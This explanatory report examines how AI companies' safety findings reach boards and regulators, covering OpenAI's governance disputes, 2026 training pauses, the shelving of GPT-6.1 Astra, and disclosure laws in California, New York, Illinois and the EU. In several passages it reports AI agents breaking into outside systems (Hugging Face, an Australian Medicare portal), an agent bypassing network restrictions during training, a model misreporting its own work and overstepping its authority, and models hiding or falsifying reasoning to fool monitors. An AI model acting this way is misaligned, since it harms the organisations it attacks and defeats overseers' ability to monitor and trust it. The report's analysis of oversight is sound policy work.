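Google DeepMind releases a model externally only after "the appropriate governance function" finds the remaining risk acceptable, but its framework does not name the person or body that makes this decision. An earlier version named three councils that might approve the company's plans, but the April 2026 version is vaguer. The Institute found no executive risk officer, no audit of the framework and no board committee responsible for these risks. It could not tell which body, if any, could stop a release without the executives' agreement.

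Meta's framework is more specific and lets either its Chief AI Officer or its Director of Alignment and Risk approve a model, ask for more tests or demand more safeguards. Meta created the post of Chief AI Officer in 2025 for Alexandr Wang, whom it also put in charge of building its most advanced models. In terms of the three lines model, the first line can therefore approve its own work. Employees can anonymously report suspected breaches of the framework, but the reports go to the same two officers as well as to an internal governance team. Meta's board oversees compliance in general, but the framework gives it no stated power over a release.

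xAI's framework, dated August 2025, contains numerical thresholds for some tests but does not identify who decides or what must follow if a model crosses one. It also allows for the possibility that a model's benefits outweigh a bad result. That may sometimes be true, but somebody has to make the judgement, and an evaluator at xAI could not learn from the framework whom to convince.

| Company | Who decides on a release | What directors receive | Who can overrule the executives | Main thing undisclosed |
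|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Company leaders, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | Information on the process and decisions | The Safety and Security Committee | Whether the committee has ever halted a release |
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Officer and chief executive | Risk Report, decision and staff feedback, usually after approval | Board and Trust, if competitors' risks are a major reason for going ahead | Whether they can veto other decisions |
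| Google DeepMind | An unnamed "governance function" | Not stated | Nobody named | Who decides |
| Meta | Chief AI Officer or Director of Alignment and Risk | Not stated, beyond general oversight of compliance | Not stated | The board's power over releases |
| xAI | Not stated | Not stated | Nobody named | Who decides, advises and oversees |

The Institute's reviewers gave Anthropic a B, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C−, Meta a D+ and xAI an F for governance and accountability. The grades also reflect legal structure and the treatment of whistleblowers, so they are only a rough guide to how well each company passes on unwelcome findings.

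### The GPT-4 test in India

Before OpenAI had any of these frameworks, it and Microsoft, its largest investor, ran a joint Deployment Safety Board that was supposed to approve important releases. In late 2022 Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on users of its Bing search engine in India without the joint board's approval.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, described the test to the New York Times in June 2024 and said that the joint board did nothing to stop a wider release after it found out. A Microsoft spokesman at first denied that the Indian tests had used any OpenAI model. Microsoft later confirmed that Bing had mixed in some results from an early version of GPT-4, and that the joint board had not reviewed the tests beforehand.

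OpenAI's directors learned of the test by accident. According to *The Optimist*, a 2025 book on Altman by Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, an employee stopped one of the independent directors in a corridor after a six-hour board meeting and asked about the breach. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, were at the meeting, but neither had mentioned the breach.

The tests in India seem to have harmed nobody, and Microsoft described them as small. But Microsoft had bypassed the main safety check on the most capable language model of its time, and OpenAI's directors learned of this only because an employee happened to meet one of them and was willing to talk. The joint board could review what people brought to it, but it had no reliable way to tell OpenAI's directors about anything people had failed to submit.

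### What directors were not told before November 2023

Hagey also reports that in the same winter Altman told the directors the joint safety board had approved three controversial additions to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the independent directors, asked for the paperwork and found that the safety board had approved only one.

Toner gave her own account on the podcast *The TED AI Show* in May 2024. She said Altman had several times given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's few formal safety processes, so the directors could not know how well those processes worked. She also said the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 from Twitter, and that Altman had not told it he owned OpenAI's start-up investment fund.

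OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, Microsoft offered to hire them, and Altman returned within five days. Toner and most of the others who had voted to dismiss him left the board.

OpenAI's new directors commissioned a review from the law firm WilmerHale, which interviewed dozens of people and examined more than 30,000 documents. According to OpenAI's summary in March 2024, the old board had removed Altman because trust had broken down, not because of worries about product safety or the pace of OpenAI's work. The firm also concluded that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. Bret Taylor, the new chairman, cited these conclusions when he rejected Toner's criticisms.

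The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Toner complained that the directors depended on Altman alone for their information and had stopped believing him. She did not claim that they had discovered a particular dangerous model. OpenAI published only a summary of the law firm's review, so it is hard to judge how thoroughly the lawyers examined what Altman had said about safety approvals.

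The dispute also showed that a legal power may be hard to use, because the directors could dismiss the chief executive but could not make the staff accept it. Many employees had a financial reason to want him back, since OpenAI was arranging for them to sell shares at a valuation of about $86 billion. Others said that the board had never properly explained itself. If the directors had shown the staff a written record of the approvals that Altman had misdescribed, their case might have been easier to defend.

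### Jan Leike and the missing computing power

Jan Leike's complaint in May 2024 was about the resources a team needs before it can find anything. He and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, had led a team that studied how people could control AI systems much more capable than themselves. OpenAI announced the team in July 2023 and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, spread over four years.

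Leike resigned ten months later, within hours of Sutskever's announcement that he was leaving. A few days later he wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's priorities for some time, and that his team had been "sailing against the wind". Fortune then reported, citing about half a dozen unnamed sources, that the team had never received anything close to its 20% and that managers had repeatedly refused its requests for computing time. OpenAI closed the team and moved its work to other groups. In reply to Leike, Altman agreed that the company had much more to do.

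OpenAI had given no yearly schedule for the promise, so it could still have kept it later. Leike's team also did research rather than pre-launch tests, so his account is only indirect evidence about evaluators. But any team that needs computing time faces the same problem. Managers who refuse it do not have to reject a finding, because the team has not yet been able to produce one.

Leike disagreed with the leaders directly and openly, so they knew his objections. When he failed to persuade them, he could only resign and explain why in public, as David Robinson did two years later. Under the 2025 commitments, someone in his position could also try to persuade the Safety and Security Committee, but its stated powers cover safeguards and releases, not a shortage of computing time for research.

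### The training pauses of 2026

Unwelcome findings had more effect in the second half of 2026. In August OpenAI disclosed that it had paused two weeks of reinforcement-learning training for models intended for release. In reinforcement learning, a model learns by trial and error, with rewards for success. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* adds that OpenAI's largest planned training run and many projects related to Astra or to cyber-attacks were still on hold.

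These pauses kept staff from proceeding with their work until the training runs met the new requirements, for "as long as it takes", according to Amelia Glaese, a vice president of research and safety, quoted in Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*. OpenAI's new monitoring also required about 20% more computing, according to Constantin.

Two pieces of bad news from different sources lay behind the decision. The first was the July break-in at Hugging Face. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, but according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, OpenAI worked out only on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. Its evaluators could hardly have told their directors before then.

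The second was the internal finding that Astra might have reached the Critical cyber threshold. At that threshold, OpenAI's framework required the company to halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI paused some of the work, collected more evidence and concluded on 1 September that Astra did meet the threshold, according to its *Path to Astra*. It launched the model that month with extra safeguards. The finding led to delay and stricter conditions, roughly as the framework required, although OpenAI was rewriting the framework at the time.

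OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told reporters that the industry urgently needed to improve safety, and the company said the changes were not only a response to the Hugging Face breach. That is plausible, because the Astra result would have required some action on its own. But the company had also just seen its models attack a real business, which must have made it harder to dismiss the result as theoretical.

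In late September OpenAI paused training again, this time for some of its most advanced models. The Press Trust of India reported that the company did so because an agent had bypassed network restrictions during training on 20 September and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The Associated Press linked the pause to incidents over the summer in which OpenAI's agents had probed American government websites. If the Press Trust's account is right, OpenAI reacted within days to a problem its own staff or monitoring had caught, before it had caused any known damage.

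After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic announced that its own models had also broken into real organisations during tests. Anadolu Agency reported that these incidents dated back to April. In a post of 31 August, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic said that it had paused its higher-risk training environments, the simulated settings in which a model practises tasks, for several weeks and had halted cyber evaluations by outside organisations. Evidence of the break-ins had existed for months, but Anthropic acted on it only after OpenAI's disclosure had shown what to look for.

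### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra is the best example of an internal test result stopping a product. The company had planned to launch the model in October 2026. On 28 September, the day before its annual developer conference, where it has often presented new products, OpenAI announced that the model had not met its standards.

The model wrote better than its predecessors and was better at completing demanding tasks from start to finish. Reporter.gr's *Η OpenAI ακυρώνει την κυκλοφορία νέου μοντέλου τεχνητής νοημοσύνης λόγω ανησυχιών*, a Greek summary of a Wall Street Journal report, describes it as worse in two ways. It was more deceptive than GPT-6 Astra and did not always tell users truthfully what it had and had not done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes tried to use outside tools and services when this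 might be unsafe.

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that making a model safe conflicts with making it less lazy, since a model that stops and asks at every obstacle is safe but lazy. GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier models, but Jain said it "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authority and reporting honestly on its work (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

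No outsider had seen the model misbehave, so the decision must have started with OpenAI's own tests. The head of safety systems explained it to the press under her own name, which suggests that the people responsible for the tests had standing in the company. The news reports do not explain how the decision was made, and neither Rai nor Reporter.gr mentions a recommendation from the Safety Advisory Group or board involvement.

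This finding was easier to accept than most. Customers would soon have noticed a model that lied about its work, so OpenAI also had a commercial reason to hold it back. The company had other products to sell, too. It had introduced GPT-6 Astra earlier in September and two more models a week before the announcement, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*, and it promised others soon. An evaluator might meet more resistance after finding that a flagship model could help to make a biological weapon, because ordinary customers would never see that flaw.

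### Findings and outside scrutiny

By the time of the announcement, OpenAI had been under scrutiny for more than two months. It had disclosed several incidents since July, including one in which an experimental model got into an Australian health database. Researchers and officials were calling for stricter oversight. Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei had called for slower development, and releasing a more deceptive model in the same month would have been awkward for Altman.

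The events of 2026 cannot show how much of the effect was due to this scrutiny. A company where serious findings delay launches nine times in ten, regardless of outside attention, would probably have delayed its launch in the autumn of 2026. So would a company where they do so nine times in ten when outsiders are watching but only twice in ten when they are not. To distinguish the two, an observer would need to know how each handled a bad result when outsiders were not paying attention.

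The evidence from before 2026 is thin. Complaints about OpenAI mostly concerned rushed tests and broken promises of resources, and the company had not publicly abandoned a finished flagship model because of its own safety tests. But models were less dangerous then, so there may have been fewer findings that justified a delay. A company that quietly postponed a launch would also have had little reason to announce it, so such cases would be missing from the record.

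Amodei delayed the training of Anthropic's next model by six weeks as a precaution, which is a partial exception. The delay shows that a company can slow down without having been caught doing something wrong, although the whole industry was under suspicion at the time.

Internal findings probably influence AI companies most when outsiders are also paying attention. OpenAI needed testing to learn that GPT-6.1 Astra was more deceptive than its predecessor, but in other years that result alone might not have been enough to delay the launch. The recent decisions are therefore less reassuring about the future, because evaluators who can get their way only while journalists and officials are watching will lose influence when attention moves elsewhere.

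### The employees who spoke to Axios

On 24 November 2026, two months after OpenAI shelved the model, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed the companies' most powerful internal models could be released safely. Mills, who writes for Axios, cited more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates.

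Her sources said the unreleased models were far more capable than the public ones and had been difficult or even impossible to contain in some internal tests. Some models hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it to satisfy the people monitoring them. Some employees thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

The claim about executives has a narrower basis. "Multiple" employees told Mills that their leaders had lost touch with how serious the risks were, and some people with direct knowledge of the models feared that executives would put profit first. She does not say how many people were in either group. Her sources are also anonymous and probably more worried than their colleagues, since people who are content at work rarely contact a reporter. The article is good evidence that serious concern exists inside both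 companies, but it cannot show how common that concern is.

OpenAI answered that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson replied that a model can be dangerous even if it is never released, and that Anthropic was prepared to delay or withhold its work at a cost to itself. The spokesperson added that Anthropic had already delayed training a recent model to improve security. Both answers address the risk itself, but as IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* pointed out, the Axios article gives no reply from executives to the fear that they would put profit before safety.

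The executives' public statements are some evidence against the claim that they are out of touch. Altman had praised his chief scientist's proposal to limit AI development across the industry, and Amodei had written an essay on slowing it down. But leaders can understand a risk in general and still underrate a specific test result, or accept a danger that their employees would not. The employees may have been heard in full and then overruled, as Leike was. If so, a better reporting line would not have satisfied them.

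Mills describes a proposal, supported by some people inside and outside the companies, to stop releasing the most capable models and keep them for internal use. This would test the reporting lines, because most of their safeguards apply when a company is about to release something. OpenAI (2025) described its board committee's role as oversight of major model releases, and the company's legal framework covers internal use in only some cases. OpenAI also told the Future of Life Institute that outside testers had finished their work only after a period of broad use inside the company. If a company never releases a model, the rules may never require anyone to show the evaluators' results to a director.

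The article also prompted some politicians to ask for more direct communication from employees. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, said the American people deserved to hear from the employees themselves.

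## What companies must tell regulators

Public officials can learn about the dangers of AI from companies as well as from employees who approach them. Since 1 January 2026, California has required the companies that train the most capable AI models to tell the state some of what they know about those dangers. The European Union has had similar rules since August 2025, and rules in New York and Illinois take effect on 1 January 2027. When Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois bill in July 2026, he complained that Congress and the president had been unwilling to pass anything like it, according to WTTW News' *Pritzker Signs Landmark AI Regulation Bill That Aims to Mitigate Risks* (2026). The White House had already issued an executive order that seeks to limit state AI laws through federal lawsuits and cuts to broadband funding, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and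 transparency bill*. But an executive order can't repeal a state law, so companies have to plan to comply unless Congress or a court intervenes.

### Four duties and who owes them

These laws contain four kinds of disclosure duty, meaning a legal obligation to give stated information to an authority, investors or the public.

- The company must publish a safety framework and follow it. When it launches a major model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results.
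- It must send an authority its assessments of certain risks, even if nothing has gone wrong.
- It must report serious incidents by a deadline.
- It must not make false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks or how it manages them.

Almost all of these duties fall on the company, not its evaluators. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, places them on the "frontier developer", which in practice is a corporation. The law protects certain employees who go to the authorities, but it does not require the evaluation team to file its own report. Managers and their lawyers therefore decide whether an event counts as an incident, what goes into a summary and which passages to remove.

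An evaluator might find that a model switched off part of the company's monitoring while doing ordinary office work, then hid what it had done. In California, the company has to report this only if the incident shows that the risk of a catastrophe has materially increased. The evaluator may be sure that it does, while a manager calls it a software fault. If the manager prevails, officials will not hear about the incident or the disagreement unless an employee tells them directly.

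Courts often treat a company as knowing what its employees learn in the course of their work, so the reporting deadline could start when an evaluator makes a finding, even if a manager leaves the email about it unread. But a court would settle that question long afterwards, if the dispute ever reached one.

### California

SB 53 covers companies that have used, or intend to use, more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model. Most of its duties apply only to large developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

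The law concerns catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyber-attack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

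Every three months, or on another "reasonable" schedule that it sets, a large developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models inside the company. These summaries can include test results for models that no customer has seen. However, a company that makes no assessment has nothing to summarise. The main check against skipping assessments is the company's framework, which must describe how it assesses the risks of internal use and which it must follow.

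The California Legislature defined four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), or alters or steals them, and a person dies or is injured as a result.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model and a person dies or is injured.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

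Only the last can apply before anyone has been harmed. The company must report an incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury, the company must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

The law firm ZwillGen notes that the duty to report incidents covers all frontier developers. But the penalties, of up to $1 million per violation, apply only to large developers, and only California's attorney general can seek them. Incident reports and internal-use summaries are exempt from the state's public records law. The Office of Emergency Services will publish anonymised information about incidents each year from January 2027, so in December 2026 the public has no official count of the reports companies have filed.

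In February 2026, during SB 53's first year, the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, publicly accused OpenAI of breaking the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model that OpenAI treated as High for cyber-attacks. The group said OpenAI's framework required safeguards against misbehaviour by the model itself, and that these were missing. OpenAI denied breaking the law and said the framework required them only for models that could also act on their own for long periods. Such a dispute can lead to a fine only if the attorney general takes it up, and the outcome would then depend on wording that the company itself wrote.

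### New York and Illinois

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended final version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment brought the law much closer to California's. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that the law now identifies large developers by revenue instead of computing power. The original bill set maximum penalties of $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones, according to IAPP. Legislators cut these to $1 million and $3 million in the final text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*.

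New York kept a shorter deadline than California. A company must report an incident to a new office in the Department of Financial Services within 72 hours of determining that it happened or learning enough to reasonably believe it did. A company might argue that the first condition lets it deliberate for weeks before it "determines" anything. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) rules out that argument by keeping only the second condition.

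New York's office also has more control than California's over what it receives. Developers there need its approval to change the quarterly schedule for internal-use summaries, whereas a Californian developer can set its own schedule. Pozza, Scott and White, in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, point out that the office can also make rules, which under the law may include additional reporting requirements. The office could therefore try to require companies to report alarming test results before launch, although a company might dispute whether the office has that power.

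Illinois is the first American state to require yearly independent audits, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. From 1 January 2028, an outside auditor must check whether a large developer has complied with the law's framework and publication rules. The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls, including whether the senior people responsible for them have real power. The company must provide whatever the auditor reasonably needs, which could include test logs. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) lists the audit among the main differences between the Illinois law and the other two.

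Neither the company nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the company can't make payment depend on the result. But the company still chooses its auditor, as the factories in Gujarat did under the old rules. It also removes sensitive passages before sending the report to the state.

| Rules | In force | Who receives incident reports | Deadline | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
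| California, SB 53 | Since 1 January 2026 | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days from discovery | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | Office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours from a determination or reasonable belief | $1 million, then $3 million per violation |
| Illinois, SB 315 | From 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 2028 | Emergency Management Agency and attorney general | 72 hours from reasonable belief | $1 million, then $3 million per violation |
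| EU, AI Act and code of practice | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | AI Office | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10^25 operations to train it, a tenth of the American threshold. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents without undue delay.

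The code of practice for general-purpose AI sets out the Act's requirements in more detail. It is voluntary, but following it is a recognised way for a company to show that it complies with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. A company that does not sign has to meet the Act's requirements in some other way.

Signatories must give the AI Office a model report by the time they put a model on the European market. The report describes the tests, the results and the safeguards, and explains why the company considers the remaining risk acceptable. The company can't remove passages from the AI Office's copy unless national security law requires it. The company can send the full report up to 15 working days late if it provides an interim version on time and the AI Office thinks the company is acting in good faith.

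The report must also contain at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. This makes a result harder to hide. If the invented company samples five of the ten attempts in its second round, it has about a 92% chance of including at least one of the three successful break-ins. If it presents both rounds as one evaluation of 20 attempts, the chance falls to about 60%. An official who knew this would ask how the company decided what counts as one evaluation.

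Under the code, a signatory has two days to report that its model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment.

The code also requires each signatory to assign responsibility within the company for overseeing systemic risk (to a board committee, for example), owning it, supporting and monitoring its owners, and checking that the whole arrangement works. This closely follows the three lines model, with the board above it. An evaluator at such a company should at least be able to find out who is supposed to be told about a dangerous model.

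### The result found nine days before launch

Suppose that all four sets of rules are fully in force and apply to the invented company when its evaluators get the 3-in-10 result.

None of these laws requires the company to report the result straight away. The result isn't an incident in any of the three states or in the EU, because nobody was harmed and the model attacked a practice network on its testers' instructions. The state authorities might learn of it through the quarterly summary, but only if the company treats it as part of the risk of using the model internally. That summary, like a quarterly meeting with directors, would probably not fall due within the nine days.

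Even if the result counted as an incident, California's 15-day reporting deadline would fall six days after the launch. A 72-hour deadline would give officials six days before the launch to read the report and respond. If the company postpones the launch and builds better safeguards, it can wait until the new launch date to publish anything.

If the company launches anyway, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results by launch day. A summary that mentions only the ten failures in the first round would probably be misleading, and the company could face a penalty. "Limited cyber capability" is harder to judge, because the state laws excuse statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

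The company would also have broken the promise in its own framework not to release such a model without stronger safeguards. The state laws make that promise legally binding, which is perhaps their most important effect on internal findings. The fine is small, however. Even for a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the minimum for a large developer, the maximum for a first violation is less than one day's revenue (about $1.4 million). In the EU, a company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million.

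Managers who want to launch could argue that breaking into one network would not kill 50 people or cause $1 billion of damage, so the threshold is unrelated to catastrophic risk as the law defines it. They could also rewrite the framework. All three state laws give a company 30 days to publish a material change and its reasons. Read literally, this lets the company raise the threshold on the eighth day, launch on the ninth and publish the new version three weeks later. A prosecutor could reply that the law requires companies to follow the framework they have published, and a court might well agree.

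The EU's AI Office would be better placed than the state authorities, because by launch day it should have the model report, including the test results and the company's reasons for going ahead. It could ask for more information, test the model itself or, in a serious case, have the Commission restrict the model or withdraw it from the market. But it would normally act after the launch.

The rules also differ over which incidents companies must report. If a customer's copy of the model broke into a hospital's network and caused $20 million of damage but hurt nobody, the company would probably not have to report it in the three American states, because the harm is far below their threshold for a catastrophe. Under the European code, it could count as a serious cybersecurity breach, which the company would have to report within five days.

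### OpenAI and the Australian Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The Australian government later released almost 100 pages of emails and messages about the case, so the timeline is unusually easy to trace. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets it out.

OpenAI asked an internal agent that lacked the usual safeguards of its public models to research medical spending. Early on 19 June, Australian time, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then broke into the Medicare portal and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI later said it had found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records or personal information.

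OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, after a review of billions of past training and evaluation runs. The company had begun the review after learning that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). On 10 September, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for security tips from the public.

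About 83 days passed between the break-in and the email. For the first 54, OpenAI apparently did not know what its agent had done, and a reporting deadline could not have helped because every deadline in these laws depends on what the company knows. OpenAI knew for the remaining 29 days. If the incident had been reportable, a 72-hour rule would have required a report by about 15 August, the EU's five-day rule by 17 August and California's 15-day rule by 27 August.

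But the American laws would probably not have applied at all. Nobody died or was injured, and the damage was far below $1 billion. The agent broke into somebody else's system, which is different from deceiving OpenAI to get around its monitoring. Even if it had also deceived OpenAI, the company would have had to report this only if it decided that the deception showed a greater risk of catastrophe. Any report would have gone to officials in California, who can pass it on to the federal government but have no duty to tell Australia. The European code comes closer to applying because it covers cyber-attacks, although OpenAI could argue that it had never put the model on the market in Europe.

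Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to an Australian parliamentary inquiry on 6 October. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before it spoke to those affected. He told the inquiry that OpenAI had since learned it was "better to inform, even with partial information". An early report can be wrong, and the American laws allow for this by requiring only a short, plain statement at first and letting the company amend it.

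The Australian government was also slow. Services Australia didn't notice the email for almost 36 hours and didn't confirm the weakness in the portal until 15 September. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about the incident nine days after the email. A legal duty to report to a named recipient might have saved most of that time, since a specialist office would presumably have recognised what the message meant.

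Kwon agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered the break-in if OpenAI had not written to it. The government depended entirely on the company to search its own records and report what it found. Australia is considering mandatory reporting of cybersecurity incidents involving AI, which OpenAI says it would welcome.

### What securities law adds

A company that lists its shares, as Anthropic did in 2026, must also give information to investors. In the United States, a listed company must publish regular financial reports and announce certain events within four working days. These events include serious cybersecurity incidents, but the rule concerns intrusions into the company's own systems. It would not cover a model that can attack, or has attacked, other people's systems.

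Companies have no general duty to announce everything investors might like to know. In 2024 the Supreme Court held that pure silence does not break the main rule against securities fraud, though a half-truth can. If the invented company were listed, it could stay silent about the 3-in-10 result. But if it told investors during those nine days that the model had passed its safety tests and would launch on time, they could sue, provided the statement was misleading and the omitted result was material, meaning a reasonable investor would have considered it important. The jump in Anthropic's shares when it announced a training delay suggests investors care about such news.

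Securities law also gives executives a reason to find out what their staff know. A listed company must have procedures that bring important information to the people who write its public statements. In 2021 First American, an American insurer of property titles, paid a penalty of nearly $500,000 because its procedures had failed. After a journalist discovered that the company's website exposed customers' documents, First American issued statements about the problem. The executives responsible for those statements did not know that the company's security staff had found the flaw months earlier. Failing to pass the finding up to them was a violation even if the company had not lied. An AI company whose managers hold back a test result could face a similar case if the result matters to investors.

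This condition limits how much the public gains, because investors mainly need to know about dangers that might cost the company money. A model that slightly raises the risk of an epidemic may have no visible effect on next year's profits.

Evaluators who want to sell their shares to avoid a conflict of interest may also have to wait, because a person who knows of an important, unpublished test result generally may not trade until the company announces it. They would need to sell when they know of no such result or under a plan they had arranged in advance.

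### Do reporting duties discourage testing?

Most of these duties depend on what a company knows, so a company can reduce what it must report by learning less. Critics of mandatory reporting worry that it will lead companies to run fewer tests, or to stop testing as soon as a model passes.

A duty to report findings could lead a company to skip a test it would otherwise run. Suppose a test costs $2 million, the model has a 10% chance of being dangerous, and the test would detect the danger 80% of the time. Finding the danger early saves the company $50 million. The expected benefit is $4 million (0.1 × 0.8 × $50 million), so the test is worth running. Now suppose the company must report what it finds, and the resulting delay and bad publicity cost $30 million. The expected benefit falls to $1.6 million, and a company that cared only about money would skip the test. These figures are invented,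 and if the cost of reporting were low enough, the company would still run the test.

The effect can occur without a deliberate choice. A manager deciding whether to give the team another week can honestly think the extra tests are unnecessary, but be slightly more inclined to think so because the company might have to disclose the results.

One solution is to require companies to run tests as well as report the results. In the example above, an expected penalty of just over $0.4 million for skipping the test would again make it worth running. The EU's AI Act requires companies to evaluate their most capable models. The American states do so less directly, by requiring each company to follow the framework it wrote for itself, which gives companies a reason to promise few tests or describe them vaguely. Illinois's auditors will be able to check whether a company did what it promised, but the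 law does not require them to judge whether those promises were adequate.

Legislators can also keep incident reports out of the public record, as California, New York and Illinois all do. This should reduce the damage that reporting does to a company's reputation, but it also means that researchers and other companies can't learn from the details, and the public can't judge whether officials responded sensibly.

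The Medicare case offers some evidence on both sides of whether reporting duties discourage companies from looking for incidents. OpenAI searched its old records although it must have expected to find embarrassing incidents, and it said it was spending over $500,000 a day on the review. It has since told more than 100 organisations about incidents involving its agents. Reporting duties evidently don't have to stop a company from looking. But OpenAI was under intense scrutiny after the Hugging Face attack, and few of the incidents it was looking for would have been reportable under the American laws. Its search also led to a parliamentary inquiry, which other companies will have noticed. Anthropic told the same inquiry that it knew of no incidents involving Australian government websites, but this is reassuring only to the extent that Anthropic searched as thoroughly as OpenAI did.

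Chemical companies have had a similar duty since the 1970s, when American law began requiring them to tell the Environmental Protection Agency promptly if they learn that a chemical poses a substantial risk. In 2005 DuPont agreed to pay $16.5 million to settle claims that it had withheld information about a chemical used to make Teflon, including evidence from 1981 that the chemical had passed from a pregnant worker to her baby. DuPont did not admit breaking the law. The duty had not stopped the company from testing its workers, but the agency did not learn of the result for about 20 years. This one case can't show how many tests other companies decided not to run.

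Regulators could weaken a company's incentive to avoid finding problems by asking how thoroughly it had tested. A report could give the number of attempts, the hours of work, the version of the model and the reason testing ended. If the hypothetical company reported its ten early failures, it would then also have to disclose that it had used poorer tools and stopped after the first round.

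## Employees who act for the regulator, and outside evaluators inside the company

Disclosure laws leave officials dependent on what a company's managers look for and decide to send. Two other arrangements can reduce that dependence. One is delegated authority, in which a regulator lets some of a company's employees make checks or approvals on its behalf. These employees already know the product, and they owe a duty to the regulator as well as to their employer. Aviation has used delegation for decades. The other arrangement is to embed outside evaluators in the company with access close to that of its own staff, which AI companies have only recently begun to allow.

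### How Boeing's employees approve Boeing's aircraft

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, has long relied on people outside its staff for some safety checks. In March 2019 its acting head, Daniel Elwell, told senators that the agency would need roughly 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion to do all of this work itself. Manufacturers' engineers also tend to know a new design better than officials do.

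The FAA used to appoint individual engineers at Boeing and deal with them directly. In 2009 it moved Boeing to an Organization Designation Authorization, under which Boeing selects and manages a unit of employees who act for the FAA, and the FAA supervises the unit as a whole. When Boeing was developing the 737 MAX, the unit had more than 1,000 members, and the FAA office that oversaw it had about 45. An approval goes through these steps:

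1. Boeing applies for approval of a design and agrees with the FAA which safety rules apply.
2. Boeing writes certification plans. Each covers one part of the aircraft and explains how tests or calculations will show that it meets the rules.
3. The FAA decides which plans to check itself and which to delegate to the unit.
4. Boeing's engineers carry out the tests and calculations.
5. For a delegated plan, members of the unit review the results on the FAA's behalf and decide whether the design complies. Boeing continues to pay them.
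6. The FAA issues the certificate, relying on the unit's decisions as well as its own.

In the third step, the FAA delegated a much larger share of the plans as work on the MAX progressed. Early on, it delegated 28 of 87 plans (32%), according to a 2020 report by the Transportation Department's inspector general. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91 (87%), including the one that covered the flight-control software.

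### What Boeing's staff knew about the 737 MAX

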